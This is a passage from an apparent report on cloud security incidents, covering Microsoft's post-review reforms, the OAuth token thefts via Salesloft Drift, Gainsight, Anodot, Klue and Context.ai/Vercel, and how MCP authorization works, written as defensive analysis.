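In *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*, written testimony for the June 2024 House hearing, Smith (2024) accepted responsibility on Microsoft's behalf for every issue the Board had raised and apologized to those affected. Of the Board's 25 recommendations, 16 applied to Microsoft, and Smith wrote that the company was acting on all 16 and would also tie part of its senior leaders' pay to security. According to The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024), Smith was less consistently contrite at the hearing, accepting responsibility at times but also deflecting criticism and asking the government to impose consequences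 on hostile states.

The work forms part of the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme that Microsoft began in November 2023. TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report* (2024) covered the first results, and Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) and a later Microsoft summary brought them up to November 2025. On the points that mattered in the Exchange intrusion, the company reported the following:

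| Practice | Microsoft before the intrusion | Progress that Microsoft reported |
|---|---|---|
| Key rotation | Manual for consumer keys, then none from 2021 | Automatic by September 2024 |
| Key storage | Too little protection for consumer keys, in the Board's view | Keys in dedicated security hardware by September 2024; about 95% of the machines that sign enterprise tokens in a more protected environment by November 2025 |
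| Token checks | Many different software libraries | Standard libraries check 73% of enterprise tokens for Microsoft's own applications in September 2024, 90% in April 2025 and over 94% in November 2025 |
| Comparing tokens with a record of those issued | No such check on the forged tokens | "High coverage for critical tokens" by November 2025 |
| Reach of each key | One key for all consumer accounts and, through the flaw, enterprise accounts | Narrower reach for many types of key by November 2025 |

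These are Microsoft's own figures, and the last two rows are too vague to test. The increased use of standard libraries bears most directly on the 2023 flaw, since the mail developers had wrongly assumed that their library did the whole check. Robert Joyce, who served on the Board, offered some early outside support in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (Joyce, 2024), crediting Microsoft with significant effort to replace outdated technology and improve its basic security.

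In April 2025 Microsoft apparently still had not confirmed how the key was stolen, as it described its improvements as protection against the methods that "we suspect the actor used". Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three of the Secure Future Initiative's objectives as met, three as nearly complete and twelve as making significant progress. Microsoft has also been removing stored credentials that an intruder could use to move from one customer's or system's area into another. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) lists that work as 98.7% complete, up from about 94% in April 2025.

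In July 2025, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw that could have let an attacker cross between customers in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider for organizations. Each customer has its own tenant, a separate area within the shared service. *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) explains that an older Microsoft interface failed to check which tenant certain internal tokens came from, so it would have accepted a token from one tenant as permission to act as any user, including the most powerful administrators, in almost any other. Mollema reported the flaw on July 14, Microsoft fixed it worldwide by July 17, and in August it restricted who could obtain such tokens. Microsoft gave the flaw a public identifier, CVE-2025-55241, on September 4, and Mollema published the findings on September 17. MITRE's entry in the public register of vulnerabilities, *CVE-2025-55241*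 (2025), rates its severity 10 out of 10. Microsoft found no abuse in its own records, but an intruder could have used the flaw without leaving a trace, according to SecurityWeek (2025). As in 2023, Microsoft told customers they did not need to act.

Microsoft disclosed the Entra flaw partly because of a change the Board had sought. Cloud companies often kept quiet about flaws they could fix without their customers' help, and the Board had asked them to publish all such flaws. By November, Microsoft had published 53 of these notices in 2025. The Stack (2025) called the Entra notice "bare-bones", and most of what customers could learn about the danger came from Mollema.

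### The Board loses its members

By the time Mollema found the flaw, the Board had no members to investigate it. On January 20, 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the presidency, acting homeland security secretary Benjamine Huffman issued a memo dismissing the members of all the department's advisory committees. The stated reason was to end the "misuse of resources", according to TechTarget's *Cyber Safety Review Board axed in DHS cost-cutting move* (2025). The memo did not mention the Board by name, according to TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal* (2025).

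The Board was in the early stages of reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into telecommunications companies. One dismissed member told Axios that the Board had needed a few years to work out how to run its investigations (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025). Katie Moussouris, a former member, expected any new members to have to restart the Salt Typhoon review.

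In February 2025 Troy Edgar, then the nominee for deputy homeland security secretary, told senators that the department would reinstate the Board "at the right time". MeriTalk (2025) reported that the department had said little more by the end of May, when four senators wrote to ask it to re-establish the Board (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, 2025).

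Members of Congress have since proposed new investigative bodies that would cover AI. Senator Ed Markey's September 2026 bill would create a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and oversight failures at AI companies (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). In November, a bipartisan group proposed a review board for both cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Lawmakers have also proposed safeguards for the AI agents that federal agencies use.

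## Salesloft Drift, 2025: tokens held by an AI chat agent's maker

In August 2025, intruders copied customer records from hundreds of companies using tokens the companies had approved for Drift, an AI chat agent. Drift's owner, the sales-software company Salesloft, stored the tokens so that the agent could work in its customers' accounts, and the intruders stole them from Salesloft.

### Why Drift had the tokens

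Drift is a chatbot for company websites. Cloudflare, which speeds up and protects other companies' sites, used it to let any visitor get in touch. Businesses typically connected Drift to Salesforce, a cloud service that stores customer contacts, sales and support requests, so that their sales teams would have a record of the conversations. Some also connected it to their Google Workspace email or to other services.

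For each of these connections, the customer approved a consent grant and Drift received a token, much as the purchasing agent did in the pump-housing example. Drift also held refresh tokens. Salesloft, the vendor, stored all of these tokens in Drift's cloud environment at Amazon Web Services (AWS), where one intruder could reach many customers' tokens at once.

Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) accurately describes Drift as an app "installed by individual customers", but those separate decisions left hundreds of companies relying on Salesloft to protect the tokens it stored.

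### From GitHub to the customers' records

The break-in began with Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing and managing code. According to Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that investigated for Salesloft, the intruders had access to the account from March to June 2025 (The Record, *Salesloft*). They downloaded code, added a guest user and spent months exploring Salesloft's and Drift's systems. They then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens.

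CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* noted in September that Salesloft had not explained how the intruders got into the GitHub account, how they moved from there to AWS, or why it stored the tokens where it did. The storage explanation would be the most useful to other vendors, because anyone who makes a connected agent has to store tokens somewhere.

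The thefts from customers ran from August 8 to at least August 18. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an advisory from Google's threat researchers, describes how attackers systematically exported large volumes of data from companies' Salesforce accounts. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace.

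Salesloft at first indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On August 28 Google warned that this was wrong and advised every Drift customer to treat any token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. The intruders had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on August 9 to read mail in what Google called a very small number of Workspace accounts. They could open only the accounts that customers had specifically connected to Drift. Google revoked those tokens and switched off the connection. A company that had connected Drift to its email but not to Salesforce had therefore gone almost three weeks without a warning that applied to it.

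Salesloft could not finish the clean-up alone. It replaced the OAuth keys it managed centrally, but some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys, which are long-lived passwords for software. Those customers had to cancel each key at the service that issued it. Salesloft took Drift offline in early September. On September 7, Salesforce restored its connection to Salesloft's main platform, which Mandiant had found to be separate from Drift and uncompromised.

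### At least 700 organizations

The best figure for the number of victims is at least 700, which Austin Larsen, a Google threat analyst and co-author of the advisory, gave to The Record. Google was well placed to count because Larsen's colleagues were tracking the intruders and Mandiant was working inside Salesloft. The figure covers the theft of Salesforce tokens. Larsen added that the warning about Drift's other connections increased the number of potential victims.

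Salesloft itself gave no number, as SecurityWeek's *Salesloft GitHub Account Compromised Months Before Salesforce Attack* pointed out. In early September The Hacker News (2025) counted only 22 companies that had publicly confirmed an impact, about 3% of Google's total. The others may have told their customers privately, but people could not have learned from public statements whether a supplier had lost their data through Drift.

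More than a dozen of the known victims were security companies, including Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler and CyberArk. Their expertise was of limited use because Salesloft held the tokens.

### Passwords in the support tickets

Larsen and colleagues judged that the intruders' main aim was to collect credentials. After exporting the customer records, the intruders searched them for passwords, AWS account keys and tokens for Snowflake, a service where companies store and analyse large amounts of data.

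Support tickets are a good place to look for passwords and keys. Cloudflare (2025) wrote that it does not ask customers for them, but that people trying to fix a problem sometimes paste them into a ticket anyway. Suppose an engineer at an online shop pastes in a key. The shop trusts Cloudflare with the key, and Cloudflare stores the ticket in Salesforce, where Drift can read it using a token that Salesloft stores. The safety of the key now depends on the security of Salesloft's GitHub account, although the engineer may never have heard of Salesloft.

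The intruders may already have been following such chains. On August 9, three days before they entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account, they tried a token that Cloudflare had issued to one of its customers, but it was invalid. Cloudflare does not know where they got the token, but suggested that it could have come from another Drift customer's records.

This second step makes it hard to say when the breach ended. Revoking Drift's tokens on August 20 stopped the intruders from using them to fetch more records, but it did not cancel the passwords in the records they already had. Only the passwords' owners or the services that issued them could do that, and they first had to find out which passwords the intruders had.

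### One customer's account

Cloudflare published an unusually detailed timeline of its breach. The intruders first entered its Salesforce account on August 12 and spent several days learning how much data it held and how the support team worked. On August 17 they copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. They then deleted the record of the export job, but Cloudflare reconstructed their actions from other logs. The stolen material included customers' contact details and correspondence, but no attachments.

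When Salesloft cut off Drift's connections on August 20, it posted a notice on its website. Cloudflare had no reason to think the notice concerned its own data until Salesforce and Salesloft notified it on August 23. Cloudflare then searched the stolen text for credentials, as the intruders presumably had, and found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced them all and found no suspicious activity involving them. It informed the affected customers on September 2, 16 days after the theft.

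Cloudflare also disconnected every outside application from its Salesforce account, not only Drift, and reconnected them with new credentials that it now replaces weekly.

Cloudflare wrote that it is responsible for the tools it selects and that when attackers compromise them, "we own the consequences". It apologized for letting its customers down. The statement doesn't settle who is legally liable, a question that lawsuits over the breach have raised, but it is fair to the customers, who had no say in Cloudflare's choice of chatbot. Cloudflare also decided what the chatbot could access. A tool that lets website visitors make contact presumably needs to add a record or look up a name, but Cloudflare's account does not explain why this one needed a token that could export the text of past support cases. Cloudflare did conclude that third-party tools must be "carefully scoped in what they can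 access".

### Genuine tokens in the wrong hands

The intruders used genuine Drift tokens, which Salesforce had issued for the customers' own accounts with the customers' consent. Checking them more strictly against a list of issued tokens, as Google does with its own tokens, would have confirmed that they were valid. In the SolarWinds and Exchange cases, by contrast, intruders forged login statements, and a better record of genuine logins could have exposed the forgeries.

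The chat agent did not misbehave either. Nobody reported that it had misread an instruction or that a visitor had talked it into revealing something. Attackers used the permissions stored for the agent without going through it, so even perfect judgment on its part would not have prevented the data loss. The case differs in this way from Hardy's confused deputy, in which the compiler itself overwrote the billing file.

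Salesforce and Google both stressed that the thefts did not result from a vulnerability in Salesforce's platform, and none of the published findings contradict them. Still, Salesforce accepted Drift's tokens from computers that had nothing to do with Drift. Using bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them, is a design choice with known risks. Cloudflare advised other companies to accept an outside application's requests only from known network addresses and to tie each session to the party that opened it. Tokens bound to the client they were issued to would be much harder to use if stolen.

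### One vendor with everyone's tokens

Storing many customers' tokens in one place does not necessarily make any one customer less safe. If 700 companies each keep their own tokens, and each has a 2% chance of losing them in a year (the same invented figure as in the pump-housing chain), an average of 700 × 0.02 = 14 companies will lose their tokens each year. If one vendor with the same 2% risk holds all the tokens, the average is still 14 a year, but all 700 companies lose their tokens together in one year out of 50, on average, and none do in the other 49.

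In practice, the vendor's risk is likely to rise above 2%. A thief who can open 700 accounts with one break-in has good reason to spend months on it, as the Salesloft intruders did. The losses can also spread, since a password found in one company's tickets may open an account at another.

A specialist vendor may, however, guard tokens better than a small business could, and a central store is easier to shut down. Salesforce and Salesloft cancelled Drift's Salesforce tokens for every customer on the same day, including customers like Cloudflare that did not yet know they had a problem. If 700 companies had held their own tokens, each would have had to notice its own theft. For most customers, the choice probably depends mainly on how quickly somebody would notice a theft, and three later breaches give some evidence on that.

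### Gainsight: tokens from 2017

Gainsight makes software that companies use to track their dealings with existing customers. On November 19, 2025, Salesforce noticed requests that used Gainsight's tokens but did not come from Gainsight's computers, and it revoked all the tokens for the connection. The next day, someone claiming to be the attacker emailed Mandiant a file of 285 tokens.

Gainsight's *How We Accelerated a Year of Security Work in Weeks*, written by its technology chief, Prem Parameswaran, dates the newest token to August 2023 and the oldest to October 2017. The attackers tested about 250 of the tokens on October 22 and used those that still worked between November 16 and 19. By late November, only about 23% of the 285 tokens, or roughly 65, were still in Gainsight's systems, because customers had replaced the others over time. The collection therefore had to be at least two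 years old.

Nobody has established where the tokens came from. Gainsight's *Mandiant Investigation Summary* (2025) reports that the company's logs showed no evidence of an active intruder, but they went back only one year, so they could not have recorded a theft in 2023. Gainsight decided to act as if the tokens had leaked from its own systems.

The number of victims is also uncertain. Google knew of more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce accounts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gainsight breach compromises major tech firms’ Salesforce instances* (2025). Gainsight's chief executive, Chuck Ganapathi, wrote in *Supporting Our Customers and Community* (2025) that the company knew of "only a handful of customers" whose data the breach had affected. Google and Gainsight may be counting different things, since the attackers did not necessarily take data from every account that a stolen token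 could open.

Parameswaran blamed the long life of the tokens, which he called common practice in the industry. Vendors had let tokens last until somebody cancelled them, because frequent expiry breaks connections and logs people out. Gainsight's tokens now renew every few hours. Each renewal cancels the previous refresh token and issues a new one, so an old copy soon becomes useless. Gainsight also restricted the network addresses from which its tokens work.

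Gainsight's customers did not get their Salesforce connection back until December 10, three weeks after the alarm, according to the company's running updates, *Salesforce Security Advisory FAQs* (Krempges, 2025). HubSpot, Gong and Zendesk, whose business software also connects to Gainsight, had each cut their own links as a precaution, and Gainsight shared Mandiant's report with them to persuade them to reconnect. Google stopped people from logging in to Gainsight with Google accounts. In January customers found that Salesforce was making them reauthorize the connection every 30 days, even if they used it constantly. Salesforce dropped the requirement two weeks later, after the two companies agreed that Gainsight's token renewal made it unnecessary.

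### Anodot: the same tokens, different results

Anodot sells AI-driven software that watches a company's business data for anything unusual. In April 2026, attackers used tokens stolen from Anodot to take data from its customers, mostly from their Snowflake accounts, according to *Active Data Theft Campaign Targeting Snowflake Customers via Anodot Third-Party SaaS Integration* by RH-ISAC, the retail and hospitality industry's group for sharing security warnings. Snowflake said the thefts affected a small number of its customers and that its own systems had no flaw.

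The extortion group ShinyHunters claimed to have reached more than a dozen organizations this way. One was the video site Vimeo, which attributed its loss to Anodot and said it had disabled Anodot's credentials and removed the connection, according to The Record's *Video site Vimeo blames security incident on Anodot breach*. Anodot did not answer The Record's questions. The group later published hundreds of gigabytes of Vimeo's data, mostly video titles and technical details but also 119,000 email addresses, according to Have I Been Pwned's *Vimeo Data Breach*.

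The attackers also tried the stolen tokens on Salesforce at least once, but teiss reported that the attempt was noticed and stopped before they could take anything. Apparently, a service can sometimes detect that a token is stolen even when it is still valid.

### Klue: cut off within a day

Klue collects information about its customers' competitors for the customers' sales teams. According to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary*, an intruder used a stolen GitHub credential on June 11, 2026, to add code to the service that connects Klue to its customers' other software. The code collected those customers' tokens. Salesforce warned Klue of suspicious activity on June 12, and Klue disabled the affected systems and replaced the tokens the same morning. Infosecurity Magazine's *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms via OAuth Tokens* instead reports that ReliaQuest,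 a security company that did not use Klue, noticed first, but in both accounts the warning came from outside Klue.

The speed did not protect the data, because the intruders had already exported records in bulk. By late June, roughly two dozen customers had confirmed losses, according to SecurityWeek's *More Klue Breach Victims Identified as Hackers Get Hacked*. Huntress (2026), a security company and one of those customers, reported that Klue sent all its customers a general warning on June 13 without identifying who had lost data. Three days later, the extortionists emailed Huntress employees, giving them 48 hours to get in touch. The intruders had taken business contacts, price quotes and sales messages from Huntress's Salesforce account, and they published the data on June 22.

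Huntress understood that the intruder got in with a credential that Klue had created for a trial connection, later abandoned, and never cancelled. It took a gentler view of responsibility than Cloudflare had, writing that such attacks can hit an organization "without any fault of their own". That is fair as far as the forgotten credential goes, since no customer could have known about it. But Huntress, not its customers, had chosen to give Klue access to its sales records.

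### From Drift to Klue

Ten months separate the thefts through Drift from those through Klue. The table compares all four cases.

| Vendor | How the intruders got the tokens | Time from first known misuse to cut-off | Organizations affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | From its AWS environment, after months in Salesloft's GitHub account | 12 days | At least 700, according to Google |
| Gainsight | Unknown; the tokens were at least two years old | 4 weeks from the first tests, 3 days from the main thefts | More than 200 potentially, according to Google; "a handful", according to Gainsight |
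| Anodot | Not published | Not published | More than a dozen, according to the attackers |
| Klue | Through code added with a stolen GitHub credential | About a day | Roughly two dozen confirmed |

Detection became faster, but it is still hard. Microsoft (2026) treats Drift, Gainsight and Klue as one pattern, in which the intruders worked through approved applications, so their requests often looked just like the vendor's normal traffic and set off none of the usual login alarms. Microsoft has a commercial interest here, since the same article announces its new monitoring for Salesforce accounts, but its description fits Cloudflare's experience. Salesforce caught the misuse of Gainsight's tokens because the requests came from unexpected computers.

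However, even if faster detection allows a same-day response, it may come too late, because the intruders copied Cloudflare's support cases in about three minutes. Shorter-lived tokens may not help either if an intruder acts quickly. Gainsight's new rules would have made its 2017 tokens useless, but Klue's intruder collected current tokens and used them almost at once.

Revoking Drift's tokens in 2025 did not change the arrangement itself or affect the tokens that Klue held. Klue had customers' tokens for nine services, including Salesforce, Google Drive, Slack and Zoom, according to *Cybersecurity Alert*, a notice from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms. The improvements that Klue announced after its own breach cover its GitHub credentials, monitoring and code releases, but not how it stores customers' tokens. Two security companies, BeyondTrust and Tanium, appear among the victims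 of both the Drift and Klue breaches.

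## Context.ai and Vercel, 2026: one employee's broad consent

The companies that lost data through Drift and Klue had chosen those vendors. Vercel, a cloud platform that hosts other companies' websites and web applications, was not a customer of Context.ai, which makes AI agents for office work. But one Vercel employee had signed up for Context.ai's product with a work account. In 2026 an intruder got into Vercel's systems by using the permission that employee had given the product, and read passwords and keys that Vercel's customers had stored there.

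### From an office suite to customers' settings

Context.ai released its AI Office Suite in June 2025. Its agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and could also act in users' other applications with their permission. According to Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), that feature worked through another company's service, which Context.ai did not name. The Vercel employee signed up with a Vercel Google Workspace account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai's product then had a token that Google accepted for the employee's work account.

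In March 2026 Context.ai discovered an intruder in its AWS environment. The intruder had probably copied the tokens of some of the suite's users, and appears to have used one of them to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. According to a security bulletin that Vercel updated as it learned more (Vercel, 2026), the intruder took over the employee's Google account, used it to get into the employee's account on Vercel's own platform, and then reached customers' settings.

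Vercel calls these settings environment variables, which are values an application looks up when it runs, such as a database's address and password. If a customer marks a variable as "sensitive", nobody can read the value back after saving it, and Vercel found no evidence that the intruder had read any of those. Vercel's systems could decrypt the others, so the intruder could obtain them in readable form. *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that Guillermo Rauch, Vercel's chief executive, stressed that the company encrypts all customers' variables in storage. That encryption protects the values if someone steals the disks, but it was little help against an intruder inside systems that routinely decrypt them.

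Other companies were also at risk, because the stolen values could be used to access databases and services outside Vercel. Vercel warned customers that deleting their projects or accounts would not make them safe, since the copied passwords could still work.

Vercel maintains Next.js, a popular toolkit for building websites, and tampering with it could have affected many sites. Vercel worked with GitHub, Microsoft and two other companies to check its published software and found no sign of tampering. Someone using the name ShinyHunters offered the stolen data for $2 million, but Austin Larsen, the Google analyst who had counted Drift's victims, thought the seller was probably an imposter, according to The Hacker News (2026). The ShinyHunters group denied involvement.

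Rauch strongly suspected that AI had helped the intruder, citing the speed of the attack and the intruder's knowledge of Vercel. Neither detail shows whether AI was involved. Vercel mentioned both in its bulletin but did not repeat the suspicion.

### What each party had agreed to

The path from Context.ai's servers to the customers' databases involved the employee and six organizations or groups of organizations. The intruder broke into two of them, Context.ai and Vercel, and took data belonging to a third, Vercel's customers.

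| Party | Part in the chain | What it had agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Vercel employee | Approved the suite's access | Context.ai's terms and "Allow All" |
| Context.ai | Ran the suite whose tokens the intruder took | Its terms with each person who signed up |
| Unnamed connection service | Linked the suite's agents to outside applications | Presumably a contract with Context.ai, which neither has published |
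| Google | Issued and accepted the token | To provide Workspace to Vercel, under settings that Vercel controlled |
| Vercel | Owned the work account and stored customers' settings | No purchase from Context.ai; settings that apparently let employees approve the suite |
| Vercel's customers | Stored passwords and keys with Vercel | Vercel's terms, and nothing with Context.ai |
| Services those passwords open | Accept whoever presents the password | Their own contracts with Vercel's customers |

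The *Terms of Service* that Context.ai used in October 2025 required binding arbitration and waived class actions and jury trials. Under those terms, the published documents and any orders made up the entire agreement. Such terms suit a person trying out a new product, but the employee connected an account that belonged to Vercel and led to other companies' secrets. Whether anyone is liable to those companies without a contract is a separate legal question.

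Vercel's customers were in the weakest position. They could have marked every variable as sensitive, and those who did were apparently unharmed. But they had no way to find out that a Vercel employee had connected a work account to an AI office suite, let alone object to it.

### Two accounts that fit together

Vercel and Context.ai each put at least some of the blame on the other, as CyberScoop noted in *Vercel's security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats*. Vercel said in its bulletin that the incident originated at Context.ai. Context.ai replied that Vercel was not its customer, and that Vercel's settings "appear to have allowed" an employee to grant broad permissions in Vercel's Workspace.

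The two accounts are compatible. Vercel explains how the token was stolen, and Context.ai explains why it was valuable to an attacker. Vercel's bulletin does not address the point about its settings, and the company declined to answer CyberScoop's questions.

The Stack set Context.ai's denial that Vercel was its customer beside a post in which Rauch called Context.ai "an AI platform customer". Both statements may be accurate. Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026) reported that Context.ai had a team account on Vercel's platform, which would make Context.ai a customer of Vercel. In that case, a Vercel employee gave broad permissions to one of Vercel's own customers. Companies usually check the security of their suppliers but have less reason to check that of their customers.

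Forrester analyst Alla Valente argued in *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach* that the attackers had exploited a "definition gap" and that the incident was predictable. A company that reviews vendors only when it buys from them will miss a service that an employee signs up for alone, so Vercel's purchasing rules could have worked perfectly without ever applying to Context.ai.

Context.ai's repeated description of the suite as a consumer product, separate from the one it sold to enterprises, was doubtful. Its launch post on Product Hunt, a site where companies announce new products, advertised board reports, contracts, sales decks and financial models. Most people who need a board report need it for work, and are likely to keep the material for it in a work account. The employee had also signed up with a Vercel account, so Context.ai had the information to recognize that its consumer product could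 reach a company's data.

Vercel still bears a large share of the responsibility, for choices that Context.ai had no part in. It controlled which outside applications its employees could connect. It also ran the systems in which one employee's account gave access to customers' secrets, and it left those secrets readable unless someone had ticked a box to protect them.

### What Context.ai knew in March

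When Context.ai found the intruder in March, it hired the security company CrowdStrike to investigate and notified one affected customer. It also closed the AWS environment and retired the office suite. Context.ai says it learned only on April 19, from Vercel and its own further work, that the intruder had probably taken users' tokens as well. It then began informing everyone affected.

At least 19 days therefore passed between the discovery and the broader warning. The Hacker News noted that Context.ai did not disclose how many customers the breach had affected. According to Vercel's bulletin, it may have affected hundreds of users across many organizations.

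Closing the servers stopped the intruder from taking more tokens but did not revoke any already taken. Context.ai's April 19 statement lists the closure among the March measures but does not mention revoking users' tokens.

Google also removed Context.ai's browser extension from its Chrome store on March 27, according to The Hacker News. The extension had a separate grant to read a user's Google Drive files. Nobody has publicly explained the removal, which may have been part of retiring the product. Removing an extension from a store does not withdraw permissions users have already given.

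It is hard to say whether a warning in March would have protected Vercel, because neither company has published the date the intruder entered Vercel's Workspace. If the intruder was already inside when Context.ai made its discovery, a warning could only have shortened the intrusion, but if the intruder entered later, revoking the token in March would have prevented it.

Context.ai may not have known in March that the tokens had been stolen, since investigators can find an intruder without finding everything the intruder copied. But even without proof, it could have assumed the worst, as Google had told Drift's customers to do seven months earlier, and notified all the suite's users at once. That would have alarmed some users who had lost nothing.

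Hudson Rock, which sells information about stolen credentials, believes the breach began in February, when its records show that malware stole passwords from a Context.ai employee's computer after the employee searched for cheats for the game Roblox. It considered the link to the later breach highly probable because this was the only such infection at Context.ai in its database. That is suggestive, but one company's database cannot rule out other ways in, and Help Net Security reported that Context.ai had not disclosed how the intruder first got access. The security company Trend Micro (2026) initially dated the start of the intrusion to June 2024 but corrected its analysis because of the February date.

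Hudson Rock added that it had obtained the stolen credentials more than a month before Vercel's announcement, and that acting on them promptly could have "completely prevented" the attack. This is a good argument for monitoring for stolen passwords, but it also promotes Hudson Rock's services. Hudson Rock's report does not mention any attempt to warn Context.ai.

### From April to October

Vercel announced the breach on April 19 and told a "limited subset" of customers to replace their credentials immediately. On April 22, after searching its logs more widely, it reported that the same intruder had compromised a small number of additional accounts. It also reported a small number of customer accounts with signs of compromise that seemed unrelated to the April incident. TechRadar's *Vercel identifies more accounts 'with evidence of prior compromise'* described this second group in Vercel's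 wording at the time, which could suggest an earlier break-in at Vercel itself. Vercel has since clarified that those compromises did not appear to have started on its systems.

Vercel also made new variables sensitive by default. Forrester's *Game Over For Trust* points out that users can still turn this setting off. But the change should protect people who never think about it, including those who quickly build an application with an AI coding tool and paste in its passwords. The Stack had said that group should replace their credentials first.

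Vercel then did not update the bulletin for almost six months. On October 16, 2026, it added one sentence to announce that it had completed all remediation and closed the incident. It still had not disclosed how many customers were affected or when the break-in happened, and it had not discussed the Workspace settings that Context.ai had blamed.

### Why agents invite broad permissions

An ordinary application has a fixed job, so its maker can list the scopes it needs in advance, and a customer can judge whether they are reasonable. A calendar tool, for example, needs access to the calendar. Office agents get access before they get a task. Context.ai's launch post told users to first connect their tools, including Gmail, Slack, Google Drive and more than 40 others to choose from, then let the suite learn their style, and then give it a task.

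When a user approves such a product, neither the user nor the maker knows what access the agent will need. The first task might be to build a sales presentation from files in Drive, and the next to summarize a meeting arranged by email. A narrow grant would make the agent fail at some tasks or stop to ask for more access, so a broad grant suits both the maker and the user because the product works the first time.

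Suppose the buyer in the pump-housing example asks an office agent for a report on late deliveries. The agent needs one spreadsheet and the emails from one supplier. But scopes usually describe a kind of data, such as files or mail, and the narrowest scope that lets the agent find the spreadsheet may cover every file the buyer can open. The permission also remains after the agent finishes the report, unless somebody withdraws it. An intruder who steals the token can use all the access it grants, including access to files the agent never needed.

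Jaime Blasco, technology chief of Nudge Security, which sells tools for tracking such connections, told The Hacker News that the attack required no new AI technique. Blasco thinks agents make an existing problem worse because their makers collect broad permissions from many customers and are often young companies without mature security.

An agent could instead request short-term access to a particular file when a task requires it. This works best when the user is at the keyboard, since an agent working overnight has nobody to ask. South's warning about people approving requests by reflex also applies. For unpredictable tasks, a company might do better to give the agent a separate account that contains only one project's files. The user could then grant access to everything that account can reach without exposing the rest of the company. However, someone has to copy the files into the account,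 and the agent will miss anything that nobody thought to copy.

### Employee consent and administrator consent

Companies can let employees decide whether an outside application may use their work accounts (user consent) or require an administrator to approve the application before it gets access (administrator consent). Services such as Google Workspace and Microsoft's Entra ID support both, and also let companies limit employees to approving low-risk requests.

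User consent lets the person who wants the tool decide, while the company and its customers bear most of the risk. An administrator can weigh that risk, ask the vendor for narrower access, or refuse. If Vercel had required administrator approval, the employee's click would have produced a request instead of a token. An administrator might still have approved it, but would have had to consider why a presentation tool needed so much access.

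Approval also leaves a record of which vendors hold the company's tokens and who agreed to it, so the company knows whom to call when a vendor announces a breach. Even without prior approval, a company's Google administrators can see which applications employees have connected and revoke their access. Vercel urged other companies to check for Context.ai's application this way.

Requiring administrators to approve applications causes delays. If a company has 500 employees who each try two new tools a year (invented figures), its administrators could receive 1,000 requests, which would take 250 hours to review at 15 minutes each. Many requests would be for the same tools, so the real burden should be smaller, but slow reviews encourage people to use personal accounts, where the company can't see what they do. A sensible compromise is to let employees approve applications that only confirm their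 name and email address, and to review any that can read files or mail.

Administrator approval does not secure the vendor, however, as the Drift thefts showed. An administrator who approves an agent for the whole company can also expose far more data than one employee, whose consent normally covers only what that employee can reach.

### Microsoft's old test application

A break-in at Microsoft that began in late 2023 involved permissions of this more powerful kind. On January 12, 2024, Microsoft discovered that intruders from Russia's SVR, the agency behind the SolarWinds campaign, had been reading some of its corporate email, including that of senior leaders and members of its security and legal teams. According to Microsoft, the intruders entered through an old test account that lacked multi-factor login. They then gained access to the mailboxes through an old test application that still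 had extensive permissions in Microsoft's corporate systems.

In the Vercel case, one employee gave an outside company's product too much access. In Microsoft's, the application was the company's own, and the excessive access was left over from testing. Requiring employees to ask an administrator would probably have made no difference at Microsoft, since permissions this broad ordinarily require an administrator's approval anyway. Microsoft needed somebody to notice that the application no longer had a purpose and remove its access. An approval that expires unless renewed would have prompted an administrator to check whether the application was still needed.

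Some Microsoft customers had emailed login details to the company, and CISA warned in April 2024 that the intruders were using information from the stolen messages to try to enter customers' systems. It ordered the affected federal agencies to identify what their correspondence had exposed and to replace any compromised credentials.

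## Flaws in the connections between AI agents, 2025 and 2026

The intruders who stole tokens from Drift and Context.ai didn't have to interact with the agents, but the connections that agents use to reach tools and other agents can also have flaws. The two main standards for these connections are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which links an agent to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which links it to other agents. In the pump-housing example, the purchasing agent could send its order to the supplier's sales agent over A2A, and the sales agent could then look up the supplier's stock over MCP.

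Both protocols can help establish who sent a request, but it is mostly up to the companies that build and run the agents to decide whether the recipient should carry it out.

### The Model Context Protocol

An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as a search of the stock list, to AI applications. The MCP client is the part of the application that calls the server. Anthropic created MCP, and its fifth and current version came out on July 28, 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that the protocol's software kits are downloaded more than 400 million times a month, four times the rate at the start of the year. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026, in public MCP repositories.

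A server does not have to check who is calling. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the part of the specification that covers permission, makes the whole procedure optional. If a company running a server on the web does use it, the procedure is a version of OAuth:

1. The client calls the server without a token. The server refuses and tells the client where to find its authorization server.
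2. The client sends the user's browser to the authorization server and names the MCP server it wants to use.
3. The user approves, and the authorization server issues an access token for that MCP server.
4. The client attaches the token to every request. The MCP server checks that the token is valid and that it was the intended recipient.

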